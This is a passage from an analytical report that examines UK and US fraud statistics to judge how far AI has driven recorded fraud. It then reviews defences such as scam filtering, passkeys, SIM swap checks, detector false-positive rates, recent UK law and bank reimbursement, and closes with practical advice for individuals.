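The published figures don't show how much of the recorded fraud involved AI. Cifas says in its March 2026 press release that AI is accelerating fraud, but neither that release nor the August one on the half-year figures gives a number of cases that involved AI. Neither do the articles on *Fraudscape 2026* and its half-year update in Biometric Update and Infosecurity Magazine. British police and the FBI have counted victims who mention AI, and these make up roughly 0.3% and 2% of reports respectively. Both counts miss the fakes that nobody recognised, and they mostly cover different kinds of fraud from those in the NFD.

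### Cases and intelligence

*Fraudscape* combines data from Cifas' two databases with intelligence from members, partners and law enforcement, according to Cifas' August release. The databases record cases, each with a type and a filing reason such as "false identity" or "funds received – money muling". The intelligence is what investigators and police tell Cifas about criminals' methods. For instance, a bank might report that several recent applicants had sent selfies that looked computer-generated. The warning may be right and useful, but Cifas can't turn it into a percentage without knowing how many selfies the bank examined and what other banks saw.

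Cifas' statements about AI are best read as part of its intelligence rather than its case counts. In August it attributed the growing concern about synthetic identities, AI-enabled impersonation and doctored documents to "Cifas intelligence". The March release is less clear, because it places general remarks about AI among the case counts, and Mike Haley credits "data and intelligence" for the finding that AI is accelerating crime. A reader could easily take the 6% rise in cases as a measure of AI's effect.

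Some of the coverage went further. Invezz called the March figures an "AI-driven fraud surge". Biometric Update, citing the full report, wrote that the availability of generative AI tools had fuelled the identity fraud cases, although it also reported that those cases had fallen by 3%. The previous summer, Mortgage Soup's *AI fuels record surge in identity fraud* covered the figures for the first half of 2025, but the record that year was for all types of case combined, and identity fraud was 7% lower than a year earlier. AI could still have contributed, because identity fraud might have fallen further without it.

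The National Crime Agency also relies on intelligence. Its *National Assessment Centre Fraud assessment 2025* (2026) calls it "almost certain" that criminals will increasingly adopt generative AI, and "highly likely" that language models are contributing to a significant growth in phishing. These phrases express the analysts' confidence, not how many frauds involve AI. The agency also judges that criminals currently use AI to improve existing types of fraud rather than to create new ones. If so, Cifas' case types won't show whether AI was used.

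### What a bank can see

In the invented example of Helen Marsh, the edited photograph and Ms Marsh's denial were enough for the bank to file a case, so it had little reason to investigate whether the fraudster had used AI. The bank might not have been able to tell anyway. A screenshot or compressed copy can lose the traces that detectors use, and finding no traces doesn't prove that a person made the image.

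AI is even harder to spot if the criminal used it earlier in the fraud. Suppose the man got Ms Marsh's details months before the application, through an AI-written text message about a parcel. The bank never saw the message, and she could not have known that AI wrote it. Similarly, in a takeover, the bank sees someone enter the correct password but can't tell how they got it.

Other fraud databases have the same limitation. *Application fraud trends*, from the credit reference agency Experian, classes 71% of the confirmed fraud cases reported to Experian's data-sharing schemes in 2025 as identity fraud. Most of these cases involved impersonation or synthetic or false identities, and a criminal can commit either kind of fraud with or without AI.

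### What victims report

The City of London Police counted 956 reports in 2025/26 in which victims identified AI as a factor, up from 193 the year before. The losses in these reports rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. The force's announcement gives no overall number of reports, but ONS's total for direct reports from the public in the year to June 2026 allows an estimate:

956 ÷ 348,944 ≈ 0.3%

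The two periods overlap by nine months, and the police assessment, unlike the ONS total, includes Northern Ireland. Neither difference is likely to change the result much.

Investment fraud made up the largest share of these reports. Victims commonly described videos in which a public figure seemed to endorse an investment. Even if all 956 reports had concerned investment fraud, they would be less than 3% of the 34,673 investment fraud reports that Report Fraud received in 2025. The £9.6 million would be about 1% of the £879.8 million lost.

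Criminals probably did use AI more in 2025/26, but the fivefold increase doesn't reliably show by how much. Public awareness of deepfakes may also have grown, and the reporting service itself changed in December 2025. One victim invested after seeing a video of a celebrity and only later saw warnings that it was probably AI-generated. Without those warnings, the victim's report might not have mentioned AI.

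Most of these frauds would not appear in the NFD, which has no case type for people tricked into making a payment. The closest match is reports from victims who believe criminals cloned voices to get past telephone banking security. These would count as account takeovers, but the police announcement doesn't say how many there were.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives a larger count for the United States. The bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, and 22,364 of them were AI-related, meaning that they referred to AI. Losses reported in the AI-related complaints came to $893 million, or 4.3% of all reported losses. The FBI did not record AI-related complaints in 2023 or 2024, so it is too early to identify a trend.

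| Type of complaint | All complaints | AI-related | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% |
| Identity theft | 31,675 | 460 | 1.5% |
| SIM swap | 971 | 14 | 1.4% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% |
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% |

Of the listed crime types, identity theft and SIM swaps are the closest to what Cifas records, and AI came up in about one in 70 complaints for each. The shares for individual types may be slightly low, because about 40% of the AI-related complaints don't appear under any listed type.

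The differences between the rows may reflect how easily victims notice AI more than how often criminals use it. A strange video of a celebrity makes people think of AI, but an email gives few clues about whether AI helped write it. Phishing has the lowest share in the table, although the NCA considers it highly likely that language models are increasing its volume and sophistication.

The FBI's method can also overcount. Someone who lost money on a bogus "AI trading" platform would probably mention AI in the complaint, even if the criminals hadn't used it. Investment complaints account for 71% of the AI-related losses, so this could meaningfully inflate the total.

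The FBI draws a stronger conclusion than its figures support. It compares the $632 million lost in AI-related investment complaints with more than $8 billion lost to investment fraud overall, and says the gap shows that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That is surely true of some victims, but the gap would look the same if criminals had not used AI in most of those frauds.

### What banks lose

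UK Finance sorts fraud by payment method and type of scam, such as remote purchase or romance fraud, with no separate category for AI. The foreword by BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin describes criminals using deepfakes to open accounts but gives no number. In FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms*, Ruth Ray of UK Finance says AI helps criminals polish their messages and quickly build websites that look legitimate. Her comment, like the intelligence in *Fraudscape*, is an informed opinion about methods.

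One set of UK Finance figures offers indirect evidence about AI's role. Third-party application fraud, in which a criminal opens a card account in someone else's name, fell by 13% to 21,141 cases in 2025, and losses fell by 17% to £16.1 million. UK Finance counts only frauds that cost money, so in these cases the criminal had got past the card issuer's checks. If AI-made fakes had increasingly been defeating those checks, the number of cases should have risen, unless issuers mistook many of the frauds for ordinary bad debts.

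### What identity-check companies detect

Companies that check identities for banks and other firms examine the images directly, so they don't depend on victims to notice a fake. But they also sell protection against deepfakes and choose which figures to publish, which gives them an interest in making the threat look large.

Entrust, one of these companies, linked one in five biometric fraud attempts to deepfakes in *Deepfakes, Social Engineering and Injection Attacks on the Rise*, which announced the previous edition of its annual report. That is a share of the attempts to cheat checks such as the selfie, not of all applications or all fraud. If 10,000 people apply for an account and 50 of them try to cheat the face check, one in five means ten deepfakes, or 0.1% of applicants.

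The next edition, Entrust's *2027 Identity Fraud Report*, covers September 2025 to August 2026. Deepfake detections rose by 165%, to an average of one every three minutes, or about 175,000 a year. Entrust says it has carried out more than 1 billion identity verifications. If all of those had taken place in a single year, about one check in 5,700 would have involved a detected deepfake. The billion may cover several years, which would make the share higher, but the share would reach 1% only if Entrust carried out fewer than 18 million checks a year.

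Much of the 165% may also come from growth in the number of checks. Entrust reports that the volume of injection attacks, in which criminals bypass the camera, rose by 224%, while their rate rose by only 40%. Both figures can be right if the number of checks grew about 2.3-fold:

3.24 ÷ 1.40 ≈ 2.3

If the deepfake detections came from the same checks, deepfakes per check rose by only about 15% (2.65 ÷ 2.31). The number of injection attacks doesn't measure AI use either, because a significant share of the injected material is genuine photos, videos and documents, according to Entrust.

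Document fraud fell to 2.5% of the documents checked, its lowest rate in the eight years of Entrust's reports and 44% lower than two years earlier. Digital forgeries fell from 57.5% of document fraud in 2024 to 28.4% in 2026, which is surprising because AI should make them much easier. Physical counterfeits rose from 32.3% to 61.1%. Combining these shares with the overall rates suggests that digital forgeries fell from about 2.6% of all documents checked to 0.7%.

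Entrust attributes the lower detected rate to a decline in crude attempts, which more skilful ones have partly replaced. It rated 39% of document fraud as medium sophistication, up from about 2% a year earlier. Such a large change in one year may partly reflect a change in how Entrust rates documents. Better fakes could also lower the detected rate if Entrust's checks miss them.

Other companies' figures don't establish how much fraud involved AI. Cloud, Brovin and Severyukhin (2025), who work for the identity-check company Sumsub, write that identity fraud is declining worldwide while access to AI tools makes attacks more complex. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Synthetic Identities and Agentic Bots Posing as Human* (2026) reports an 8% rise in fraud rates, based on 116 billion online transactions in 2025. It describes rapid growth in synthetic identities but lists first-party fraud, which people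 commit in their own names, as still the most reported type. The 495% rise in deepfake identity fraud in Security Management's headline is a projection for 2026 by another identity company, Shufti.

### Why did "false identity" filings fall?

Cifas members filed 35% fewer cases under "false identity" in the first half of 2026. If AI were producing many invented people, one would expect them to file more. Cifas included its concern about synthetic identities in the August press release but not the fall in false identity cases.

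Criminals may have made fewer attempts with invented identities. A real person may already have the credit history that an invented one lacks. Stolen details are also plentiful, and the NCA considers it highly likely that major data breaches at UK organisations in 2025 will create further opportunities for fraud. Filings for impersonating people at their real addresses rose by 12% in the same six months, which is consistent with a switch to real identities. In banking, the fall was not limited to invented identities, since total identity fraud involving bank accounts fell by 7%, to the 23,382 cases that Payment Expert reports.

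The other possibility is that the fake identities got better, and that lenders either wrote off the losses as bad debts or filed the cases under headings other than "false identity". For example, a criminal might invent a man called Daniel Reeve, get a credit card in his name, pay on time for a year, then borrow up to the limit and disappear. If the lender suspects fraud, it may file a case of misuse of facility, because Daniel looks like a real customer who never meant to pay. If the criminal used a real person's address and that person complains, the lender may file the case as impersonation. TransUnion's *H1 2026 Fraud Trends Report* similarly warns that the credit agency's own estimates of synthetic identity fraud cover only some kinds of credit and may be too low.

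The fall seems more likely to reflect fewer attempts, or fewer filings by a handful of members, than better fakes. To explain the whole fall, better fakes would have had to hide more than a third of such cases within a year, mainly in banking and telecoms. There is no sign that members reclassified many of these cases as misuse of facility, which also appears to have fallen in the first half of 2026. But members can file only the cases they detect, so the figures can't rule out better fakes.

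"False identity" filings would be a poor measure of AI use because criminals can also use AI to impersonate real people, as in the ABN AMRO case.

### Did AI drive the record?

There is a good argument that these counts greatly understate AI's role. Criminals may use AI mainly to collect personal details, a stage of the fraud that banks don't see. The experiment by Czybik and colleagues showed that AI can make phishing emails more effective at very little cost. Criminals can then use the details they collect for identity fraud or account takeovers, which together made up 72% of NFD cases in 2025. Any of those cases might have begun with an AI-written message and still look to the bank like fraud committed without AI.

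AI could also increase fraud without making any single attempt more convincing, because a criminal who can send ten times as many messages will probably deceive more people. Firms were improving their defences while identity fraud fell, so the fall doesn't prove that AI had little effect.

The argument for other causes starts with the fact that the 2025 record came from misuse of facility, not from identity fraud or takeovers. AI tools improved during the year, and one would expect the effect to show up first in applications with fake documents and faces. Yet false applications fell, and so did identity fraud, by 3%. Relative to the number of applications, the fall in identity fraud may have been larger. Application volumes in Experian's data rose by 8% in 2025. If that was typical of Cifas members, identity fraud per application fell by about 10%:

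0.97 ÷ 1.08 ≈ 0.90

Stolen data and weak checks are also enough to explain many frauds without AI. Cifas attributes the 2025 rise in SIM swaps to the availability of stolen personal data and to more automated attacks, which need not involve AI. The NCA describes Telegram channels and dark web markets where criminals can buy stolen data, phishing kits and tutorials. These also let people with little skill commit fraud, which is one of the main effects commentators attribute to AI. Some of the rise in recorded cases came from Cifas members filing frauds they would previously have left out.

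For the 2025 record, the argument for other causes is much stronger. AI may have kept identity fraud and takeovers higher than they would otherwise have been. But that doesn't explain why more customers misused their own accounts, unless criminals used AI to recruit many of them as money mules.

AI's share of all the cases depends partly on what counts as "involving AI". The share of the 242,000 identity fraud cases may well be small if the term covers only those where a criminal submitted an AI-made document or face, but it could be large if the term also covers those where a chatbot helped write the original phishing message. None of the evidence gives a reliable number under either definition.

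In the first half of 2026, identity fraud rose again for plastic cards and loans, but not for bank accounts. Better fake documents and faces should have helped criminals open bank accounts too, unless banks' checks improved faster than other lenders'. A change in which products criminals targeted would explain this pattern at least as well as a general advance in AI.

### What data would settle it?

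Cifas could ask members to record AI use, as it did with money muling. A yes-or-no label would have the same drawback as the muling label, because the count would rise as members got used to it. Recording whether the member had tested the document or face for signs of AI, and the result, would be more informative, because untested cases would then not count as free of AI.

A random sample could give an answer for past years too. Researchers could take 1,000 images from identity fraud cases in each year since 2022, add a group of genuine applications for comparison, and run the same detector on all of them. Suppose it wrongly flags 2% of the genuine images and catches 80% of known AI fakes. If it flags 10% of the images from fraud cases, the estimated share of AI fakes is:

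(10 − 2) ÷ (80 − 2) ≈ 10%

The estimate would be too low if the detector missed fakes from newer tools. Even an accurate estimate would show only how often criminals used AI, not how many frauds depended on it, because some criminals could have succeeded with ordinary editing software.

Lenders could look for invented identities by re-examining unpaid accounts whose holders they can't trace. If "false identity" filings fell because the fakes improved, the number of such accounts should have grown. Evidence about phishing would have to come mainly from criminals' own records, such as messages and AI chats on devices that police seize, although criminals who get caught may not be typical.

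To find out whether AI caused a rise, researchers would also need to know how many applications each firm received and when it changed its checks or filing practices. If identity fraud per application rose at firms that had changed neither, better recording could not explain the increase. Researchers could then compare the increase where criminals had to submit a document or a face with the increase where stolen personal details were enough. If AI fakes were responsible, we would expect the first to be larger.

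## Which defences work, and what has the UK changed?

Most defences against AI-assisted fraud also protect against ordinary fraud. A phone company that demands good proof of identity before moving a customer's number will stop a criminal whether a person or a chatbot wrote the request. A fraudster usually has to get past several organisations to reach the money, and each has a chance to block the fraud.

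### Scam messages and adverts

Mobile networks filter texts by features such as the sender, the link and the number of near-identical messages from one SIM card. They filter calls by the caller's number and calling pattern. A blocked message can't lead to a stolen password or a payment, so filtering helps against both account takeover and authorised push payment (APP) fraud.

The networks blocked more than a billion scam calls and messages in the year to November 2026, according to the Home Office (2026). Virgin Media O2 says its AI blocks 3 million scam calls a week on the O2 network. But in the same announcement, Cifas reports more than 15,000 cases so far in 2026 of criminals posing as mobile providers, up 85%. The number blocked doesn't show how many got through. In its Fraud Strategy of March 2026, the UK Government acknowledges that criminals restructured their texts to get past earlier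 filters, and AI makes rewording easy. Stricter filters also block more genuine messages, such as appointment reminders that a hospital sends to hundreds of patients at once.

Platforms can stop scam adverts by checking who is paying for them. They can confirm that a new advertiser works for the business it names, and that anyone advertising investments has permission from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). These checks mean longer waits and more paperwork for honest advertisers. In a test with one major platform, UK Finance found that sharing banks' intelligence increased the detection of fraudulent adverts by 30%. UK Finance doesn't say what share the platform caught before. If it was catching ten in every hundred, it caught thirteen with the banks' intelligence.

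Operation Callback, a London police campaign in early 2025, used leaflets, talks and 50 call-blocking devices to tackle courier fraud, in which criminals persuade people to hand over cash or bank cards. In three boroughs, offences that led to a loss fell by half and the money lost fell by 67%, according to the UK Government. The result is encouraging, but police had chosen the area because it was a hotspot, and unusually high numbers often fall without any campaign.

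### Stronger identity checks

A firm can make identity fraud harder by relying less on pictures of documents. Modern passports contain a chip that a phone can read. The issuing country digitally signs the name and photograph on the chip, so altering either one invalidates the signature. Checking the chip therefore defeats an edited passport image. It does not show that the applicant owns the passport, so the firm still needs a selfie check and some way to confirm that the phone's own camera took the selfie.

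These checks exclude some honest people, including those without a passport or a recent phone. They also do little to prevent misuse of facility, which drove the 2025 record, because a future money mule can open an account with their own passport and face.

The government's main technical project on AI and fraud is a framework for detecting deepfakes, including fraudulent documents and synthetic audio. In January 2026 the government held a Deepfake Detection Challenge with Microsoft's support. It has also promised to promote certified digital verification services, which check identities to a common standard. The strategy encourages financial firms to adopt the guidance but does not require them to buy a deepfake detector.

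### How many honest applicants does a check stop?

Even an accurate detector can flag far more honest people than criminals, because most applicants are honest. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 applications, of which 100 are fraudulent. If its check catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 2% of the honest applications, it will flag 90 fraudulent applications and 1,998 honest ones.

- Frauds caught: 100 × 0.90 = 90
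- Honest applicants flagged: 99,900 × 0.02 = 1,998
- Honest applicants flagged for each fraud caught: 1,998 ÷ 90 ≈ 22

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Frauds caught | Honest applicants flagged | Honest applicants per fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 90 | 1,998 | 22 |
| The check catches 99% of frauds | 99 | 1,998 | 20 |
| The check flags 0.2% of honest applicants | 90 | 200 | 2.2 |
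| One application in 100 is fraudulent | 900 | 1,980 | 2.2 |

Cutting false alarms by 90% also cuts the number of false alarms per fraud caught by 90%, but catching nearly every fraud barely reduces that number. A bank therefore can't tell from a product's detection rate alone how often it will wrongly flag legitimate customers.

Instead of refusing everyone it flags, the bank could arrange a video call with each of them. If the call clears 95% of the honest applicants and exposes 90% of the fraudsters, the bank refuses about 100 honest people and 81 fraudsters. But nearly 2,000 honest applicants have to wait for a call, and the bank has to pay staff to make the calls.

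### Signing in without texted codes

A passkey replaces both the password and the texted code. When a customer sets one up, her phone creates two linked keys, keeps one secret and gives the other to the bank. At each sign-in, the bank sends a new challenge. She unlocks her phone with a fingerprint, face or PIN, the phone signs the challenge with the secret key, and the bank checks the signature with the other key.

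Passkeys block several kinds of account takeover. The customer has no password to reuse or type into a fake website, and the phone will use the passkey only at the bank's real web address. A SIM swap doesn't help the criminal, because the bank doesn't send a code to the phone number.

The weak point of passkeys is account recovery. A customer who loses her phone needs another way to sign in, and if the bank offers a texted code, a criminal can try the same route by claiming to have lost the phone. Passkeys also can't stop a criminal from persuading a customer to sign in and send the money herself.

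The government's National Cyber Security Centre is working with companies to speed up the adoption of passkeys. The government says passkeys are easier and faster than passwords but gives no figure for the account takeovers they have prevented. It has also promised that, when Parliament has time, it will repeal the detailed technical standards for signing in to payment accounts so that the FCA can set more flexible rules.

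### Checks before a phone number moves

Until companies stop texting codes, the phone network has to protect the number. Before a SIM swap, it can text the existing SIM and wait for the customer to approve the change. It can also delay the swap or ask for identity documents in a shop. Banks can ask the network whether a number has recently moved to a new SIM and, if it has, refuse to rely on a texted code.

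Many honest people ask for a new SIM because they have lost their phone, so they can't answer the text. The network needs another way to verify them, and criminals will try to exploit it. In the Lebara case, an adviser gave in after the criminals had repeatedly failed the security questions. A delay would have given the victim time to object, but delays also leave customers with broken phones cut off for longer.

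Tougher checks show little sign so far of having reduced SIM swaps. The NFD recorded roughly 4,000 cases in each of the last two half-years. The UK Government's summary of the phone companies' voluntary fraud charter of November 2025 lists intelligence sharing, call tracing, network upgrades and AI tools, but doesn't mention SIM swaps.

### Monitoring behaviour and payments

A criminal who gets into an account may still behave differently from its owner. Banks' software compares each session with the customer's history, including the device, typing rhythm, payee and amount. A machine-learning model, trained on past payments known to be genuine or fraudulent, combines these signs into a risk score. The bank holds or questions payments with high scores.

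Monitoring can also expose money mules. Westmore and Owen found that mules often pass money on within an hour. But someone who pays rent as soon as their wages arrive produces a similar pattern, so the bank has to consider other signs before freezing the account.

APP fraud is the hardest to detect through monitoring, because the real customer makes the payment on her own phone. Mobile networks can help by sending banks real-time warnings through a system called Scams Signal. For instance, a customer who is on a long call from an unknown number while making a large payment may be following a criminal's instructions.

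Bank staff can notice things that software can't. Under the Banking Protocol, branch staff call the police if they suspect a criminal has targeted a customer. In April 2025, two vulnerable customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 came to their branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. The roofers were waiting outside in a van, and police arrested them. UK Finance says the protocol led to 12,034 emergency calls in 2025 and saved customers £58.8 million, or about £4,900 per call.

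Banks have the best figures of any sector on what they stop. In the first half of 2026 they prevented £810.5 million of unauthorised fraud and failed to prevent £343.5 million, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026):

810.5 ÷ (810.5 + 343.5) ≈ 70%

This is the same share as in 2025. Banks therefore seem only to have kept pace with criminals, though the number of unauthorised cases fell by 17%. The totals cover all of the banks' controls, so they don't show how much AI contributed.

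APP losses rose by 22% over the same period, to £316 million. When banks make it harder to steal directly from customers' accounts, criminals have more reason to trick customers into sending the money themselves. UK Finance reports that APP losses from purchase, investment and romance scams reached record highs in 2025, while losses from impersonation and invoice scams fell to record lows.

### Sharing data between firms

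No single firm sees a whole fraud. One bank may know the victim, another may know the mule, and a phone company may know the number the criminal used. Sharing data through the National Fraud Database (NFD) helps mainly against identity fraud and misuse of facility. Firms use other systems to share stolen card numbers, scam websites or suspicious phone numbers.

Claimed savings depend heavily on how each organisation defines them. UK Finance's members shared more than 929,000 intelligence records in 2025 and credited them with saving £4.9 million, or about £5 per record. Cifas' £2.4 billion is about £5,400 per case. An NFD case often involves a refused loan or card, so it should be worth more than a typical intelligence record, but a thousandfold difference makes it unwise to compare the two totals.

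Newer projects bring in phone and technology companies. VodafoneThree says in a press release (Baldock, 2026, *VodafoneThree blocks over 2 million fraud attempts for banking sector*) that it blocked more than 2 million fraud attempts in a trial created with Barclays. In July 2026, Cifas joined the Global Signal Exchange, through which organisations share signs of scams. In *Economic Crime Plan launched*, the fraud minister, Hanson (2026), said data shared with the exchange had led to the removal of 50,000 fraudulent accounts and 5,000 websites. Criminals can open new ones, so the benefit depends on how early the old ones were removed.

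Sharing also spreads mistakes, as the man with the Startline marker discovered.

### What is already law?

The Fraud Strategy is a policy paper backed by £250 million for 2026 to 2029. Some of the measures it describes were already law when it was published, and others are still plans.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reimbursement of tricked bank customers | In force since October 2024 | Banks must repay most victims of APP fraud on UK payments |
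| Online Safety Act duties on illegal content | In force since March 2025 | Platforms must limit and remove fraudulent posts by users |
| Failure to prevent fraud | In force since September 2025 | Large organisations can commit an offence if their own people commit fraud |
| Second Telecommunications Fraud Charter | Voluntary, signed in November 2025 | Phone companies promise to share intelligence and trace scam calls |
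| Online Crime Centre | Operating since April 2026 | Police, intelligence agencies and companies share data |
| Online Safety Act duties on paid scam adverts | Draft code, expected to take effect in 2027 | The largest platforms must check advertisers and remove scam adverts |
| National call-tracing scheme | Planned for early 2028 | Investigators can trace fraudulent calls and texts across networks |

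The offence of failure to prevent fraud covers fraud by people who act for an organisation, such as employees and agents, when they mean to benefit the organisation or its clients. If a salesman at a large car finance broker alters customers' payslips so that the broker earns more commission, the broker may be guilty unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent this. A social media company does not commit the offence when a stranger buys a scam advert, because the stranger isn't acting for the company.

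Separate duties will cover paid scam adverts. Ofcom (2026), the communications regulator, published a draft code of nearly 40 measures on 10 July. The draft code would require large platforms to ban advertisers who post scams and to check the credentials of anyone advertising financial services. Platforms that offer AI tools for making adverts would have to test whether criminals could misuse them. Ofcom says no major platform has all of these measures. It accepts that they could be expensive but considers the cost justified because victims lose an estimated £200 million or more a year to scam adverts.

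Ofcom's consultation closed on 2 October 2026, and the regulator plans to publish its decisions by mid-2027. Parliament must then approve the code. Anadolu Agency's *UK backs tougher rules to make tech firms tackle online financial scams* reports that ministers backed the proposals on 1 December. Once the duties apply, Ofcom will be able to fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

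### How reimbursement works

The reimbursement rules protect individuals, charities and very small businesses that a criminal tricks into making a UK bank transfer. The bank must repay up to £85,000, but it can deduct an excess of £100. In an example from the Fraud Strategy, a woman paid £10,000 to someone who had stolen a landlord's documents, and her bank repaid £9,900.

The sending and receiving banks share the cost, according to Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running*. The rules don't cover payments abroad or transfers between two accounts at the same bank, and Which? says losses from both rose sharply in 2025.

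In the first year of the rules, banks repaid £173 million, or 88% of the losses covered. Covered losses therefore came to about £197 million (173 ÷ 0.88), while UK Finance recorded £576 million of APP losses in the calendar year 2025. The two periods overlap by only nine months, but much of the money evidently fell outside the rules. Banks returned some of it anyway, repaying £354.3 million in 2025, according to the Miami Herald, or 62% of all APP losses, and 65% in the first half of 2026. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026) includes some amounts above the £85,000 cap in its reimbursement rates, so a rate below 100% doesn't necessarily mean that banks broke the rules.

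Reimbursement helps victims, but its effect on the amount of fraud is uncertain. APP losses have continued to rise since the rules began, though they might have risen faster without the rules, because banks now have more to lose from a scam. The rules were under review in June 2026, although the government says it will keep reimbursement mandatory.

### Who should pay?

Banks object that they are the only sector that has to reimburse victims, even though most scams begin elsewhere. UK Finance found that 66% of APP cases in 2025 started online and 17% through phone networks. It wants technology and telecoms companies to help pay for fraud prevention, and online marketplaces to verify sellers and offer secure payment.

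The banks' argument looks different when fraud is measured by losses. In the first half of 2026, online platforms were the source of 58% of cases and phone networks of 16%, but each accounted for 33% of losses. The average loss was about £1,300 for a case that began online and £4,700 for one that began by phone or text. Much of the online total is purchase scams, in which people pay for goods that never arrive.

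Reuters reported from leaked documents that Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, had projected that 10% of its 2024 earnings would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. Which?'s *Big Tech must tackle scam ads or face fines* reports Meta's response that the documents gave a "selective" view and that scam adverts on its platforms had fallen by more than 50%. Outsiders can't judge that fall without knowing the starting number or how Meta identified the adverts. Meta is also fighting Ofcom in court to reduce the proposed fines. Platforms do sometimes help the police. For example, intelligence from Meta led Nigerian officers to a scam centre in January 2026.

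Phone companies cite the calls and texts they block. VodafoneThree's fraud director, Rachel Andrews, told the Home Office that criminals increasingly impersonate trusted organisations through digital and social media channels.

Consumer groups mostly side with the banks on this point. In May 2026, MoneySavingExpert and Which? complained to the Prime Minister that the government had done too little about scam adverts, as Emily White reported in *Martin Lewis* (2026).

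The argument for making platforms pay is strongest for paid adverts. A platform takes the advertiser's money and can check the advertiser's identity before anyone sees the advert, whereas a bank first sees the scam when the victim tries to pay. The argument is weaker for private messages and phone calls, which companies can't check in the same way. Moving the whole cost away from banks would be a mistake, because they hold the mule accounts and have the last chance to stop the payment. Splitting the cost would give each company a reason to act, but someone would have to decide how much each had contributed to a particular fraud.

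### What an individual can do

Email is the first account to secure, because anyone who controls it can reset the passwords for many other accounts. Many SIM swaps also start with a hacked email account. A passkey is the best protection where the provider offers one. Otherwise, codes generated by an app on the phone are safer than texted codes, because a SIM swap doesn't give a criminal access to the app. Criminals can still use a fake website to trick someone into entering an app code.

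Using a different password for every account prevents criminals from logging in to one company's site with a password leaked from another. A password manager makes this practical. It also offers a saved password only on the website where the user saved it, so if it doesn't offer the password on a page that looks familiar, the page may be fake.

If a bank or phone company calls unexpectedly, the safest response is to hang up and call back on the number from its official website or app. This works even against a perfect voice clone, because the customer chooses the number. It is unsafe to read out a security code to a caller, since the code may be all the criminal still needs. Forwarding a scam text to 7726 is free and helps the networks block the sender.

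Customers who receive a text about a SIM swap they did not request should call their network immediately. If a phone loses its connection for no obvious reason, its owner should use another phone to contact the network and the bank.

People can check their credit reports for accounts or applications they know nothing about. Someone whose details have leaked can also pay Cifas for Protective Registration, which puts a warning on the NFD so that members make extra checks on applications in that name. These checks will also delay the person's own applications.

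Buying from a stranger by card is usually safer than by bank transfer, because the buyer can ask the card company to reverse the payment if nothing arrives. With a transfer, the £100 excess could leave the buyer of a cheap item with no refund. Anyone who has already sent money to a criminal should tell the bank at once, because mules pass on most of the money within a day.
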